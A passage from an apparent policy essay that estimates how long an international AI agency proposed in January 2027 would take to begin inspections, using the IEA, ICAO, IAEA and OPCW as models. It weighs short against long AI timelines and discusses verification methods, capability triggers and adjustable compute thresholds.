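The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese experts, treats fragmentation as a problem to solve and calls for the UN to be at the centre. Chesterman thinks the favourable view of overlapping bodies is too optimistic at a time when international law has so little standing. But Klein and Patrick's account has held up well as a forecast, because governments have since created almost exactly this kind of patchwork. The patchwork has no body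 that can verify compliance, and it does not make any government responsible for creating one.

### A calendar for a proposal made in January 2027

Suppose a government formally proposes an AI agency in January 2027, and its founders then work at the same pace as the founders of one of four earlier bodies.

| Pace of | Working body | First inspection or audit |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency | December 2027 | None, since members report on themselves |
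| Provisional ICAO | Mid-2028 | About 2079, for voluntary audits by ICAO |
| IAEA | November 2030 | 2035 |
| OPCW | Early 2040 | Spring 2040 |

The two bodies that opened fastest could not inspect anyone. The earliest inspection on this calendar comes in 2035, the ninth year after the proposal, and the OPCW's first inspection comes five years later.

Each date depends on circumstances that might not recur. The IAEA waited almost five years for its first inspection partly because it had nothing to inspect, whereas an AI agency would have data centres to visit on its first day. Without that wait, inspections could begin in late 2030. Much of the OPCW's thirteen years passed before the Soviet Union accepted, in August 1987, inspections that a state could not refuse. If an AI agency took only as long as the OPCW did from that point, its first inspection would come in late 2036. If governments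 already had a treaty ready to sign in January 2027, and it took as long as the OPCW's did after signature, it would enter into force in April 2031.

Campaigners have asked governments to move much faster. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for binding limits on AI by the end of 2026 and an independent body to enforce them. A year later, governments had made no such agreement, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Of the four bodies in the table, only the International Energy Agency opened within the roughly fifteen months the campaign had allowed, and its founders were allies.

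### Short and long forecasts

Whether these dates are too late depends on how fast AI advances. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

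The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of much slower progress. Its April and May survey asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction.

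The two groups' forecasts differ partly because they were predicting different milestones. Newer evidence favours the earlier dates. The expert panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But the forecast with the earlier dates relies heavily on a single estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent even under the group's most aggressive model.

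If the short forecast is right, every inspection in the table would come years too late, and even a body founded as quickly as the International Energy Agency would open only at the end of the decisive year. Panels and framework conventions could then contribute little beyond facts and wording. The United States and China would have to act directly, using their own laws and inspectors, and found an organization afterwards. Lifland and colleagues recommend something similar, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The forecast assumes no pause, so a pause would also change the forecast and give slower institutions time to form.

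The long forecast leaves much more time. An agency founded at the IAEA's pace would be inspecting about fifteen years before the experts' median date. The OPCW's pace is riskier. The experts put an 80 percent chance on the milestone coming this century and, if it does, a 25 percent chance on it coming by 2039. Together, these give about a one in five chance that it would arrive before an agency founded at that pace opened.

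But even under the long forecast, a plan that leaves verification to develop by itself would be too slow. At the Basel Committee's pace, an AI network would begin reviewing its members' rules in about 2064, and at ICAO's pace it would begin even later. A network can move faster if its members want checks early. The FATF was evaluating countries within eleven years, and at that pace an AI network would be doing so by 2038. A staged plan therefore has a reasonable chance under the long forecast if the founders decide at the start when verification will begin.

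### What governments could prepare now

Some preparation would be useful under either forecast, because it shortens the interval between a political decision and the first inspection.

Draft texts take the least effort to prepare, and negotiators saved time after Chernobyl because they had earlier guidelines to work from. Scher and colleagues have published a full draft agreement with commentary, but no government has put forward its own.

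Inspection methods need more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts a framework from the IAEA and compares possible methods by effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and setup time. It then combines the better ones into six layers, so that one may catch a cheater who gets past another. Many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments can often make up for this by allowing more access, such as by letting inspectors into data centres. But the missing tools still matter, because a government that would accept automatic monitoring of its chips might well refuse foreign visitors.

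*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US government set up a project to develop these tools, with help from the chip designer Nvidia under a defence contract. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, expects such work to make later agreements less costly and ease security worries about them. But the test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, despite good monitoring.

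Training staff takes longer than drafting a treaty. The OPCW trained its inspectors within months, but it could draw on years of practice inspections in chemical plants. Allied governments could hold similar exercises in one another's data centres without a treaty. They could work through national agencies, as the United States did with its missile inspectors.

The trigger for the next stage is the hardest part to prepare, because governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer questions about biology correctly and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from results that would convince policymakers and the public, such as those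 of a controlled trial with non-experts, and designing tests to match. Governments could agree that a particular result in such a trial would oblige them to meet within weeks and vote on inspections. They are more likely to accept a duty to vote than an automatic penalty, and the ozone treaty's compulsory reviews worked in much the same way.

### If the first body is too weak

Critics of gradual founding fear that governments will use a weak body, such as a panel or a dialogue, as a substitute for making rules. Some American officials hoped the IPCC would have this effect. But governments signed the climate convention only four years after founding the IPCC, so the panel did not delay a treaty for long, though the treaty was weak.

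The danger seems greatest when governments have not yet agreed on the next stage. PICAO and the OPCW's preparatory commission each prepared for a treaty that governments had already signed, and PICAO also had a fixed expiry date. The UN's AI panel has neither a signed treaty to prepare for nor an expiry date. Founders who begin with a weak body could reduce the risk by opening treaty talks at the same time and setting a date for the body to end unless members renew it.

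### If the first rules are wrong

The opposite objection is that a strong body founded early will enforce the wrong rules. Chesterman cites a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that acting is easy early on, when nobody yet knows what the technology will do, and more expensive later, when more is known. Chesterman's example is an American computer crime law of 1984 under which, read literally, people could have been jailed for sharing a password with their spouse.

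The disagreement over training limits shows that AI has this problem too. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Any fixed number would also become outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If negotiators set a limit in January 2027 and the agency took as long to open as the IAEA did, it would open in November 2030. At that rate, developers could by then stay under the limit and still build a model that would have needed about eighty times as much computing in January 2027.

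Founders can deal with this by making the numbers easy to change. Under one draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, members would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and other researchers want a review every couple of months. Neither schedule is practical if each change needs ratification, but ICAO and the ozone treaty both let members tighten technical rules without it.

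A time limit is a blunter remedy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1991, as the closest existing agreement to a limit on AI. It ran for fifteen years with the option of a five-year extension, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Similar terms would let governments abandon rules that had proved mistaken, but would also let a country that wanted to race leave lawfully. The balance of missiles would change little in six months, but Scher and colleagues think the United States would lose a lead of about that length in AI if it paused alone.

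The risk of writing the wrong rules is a better reason to avoid fixing numbers in the treaty than to delay inspection powers. A council can correct a threshold at its next meeting if the treaty allows it, but an agency founded without the right to inspect can take decades to gain it.
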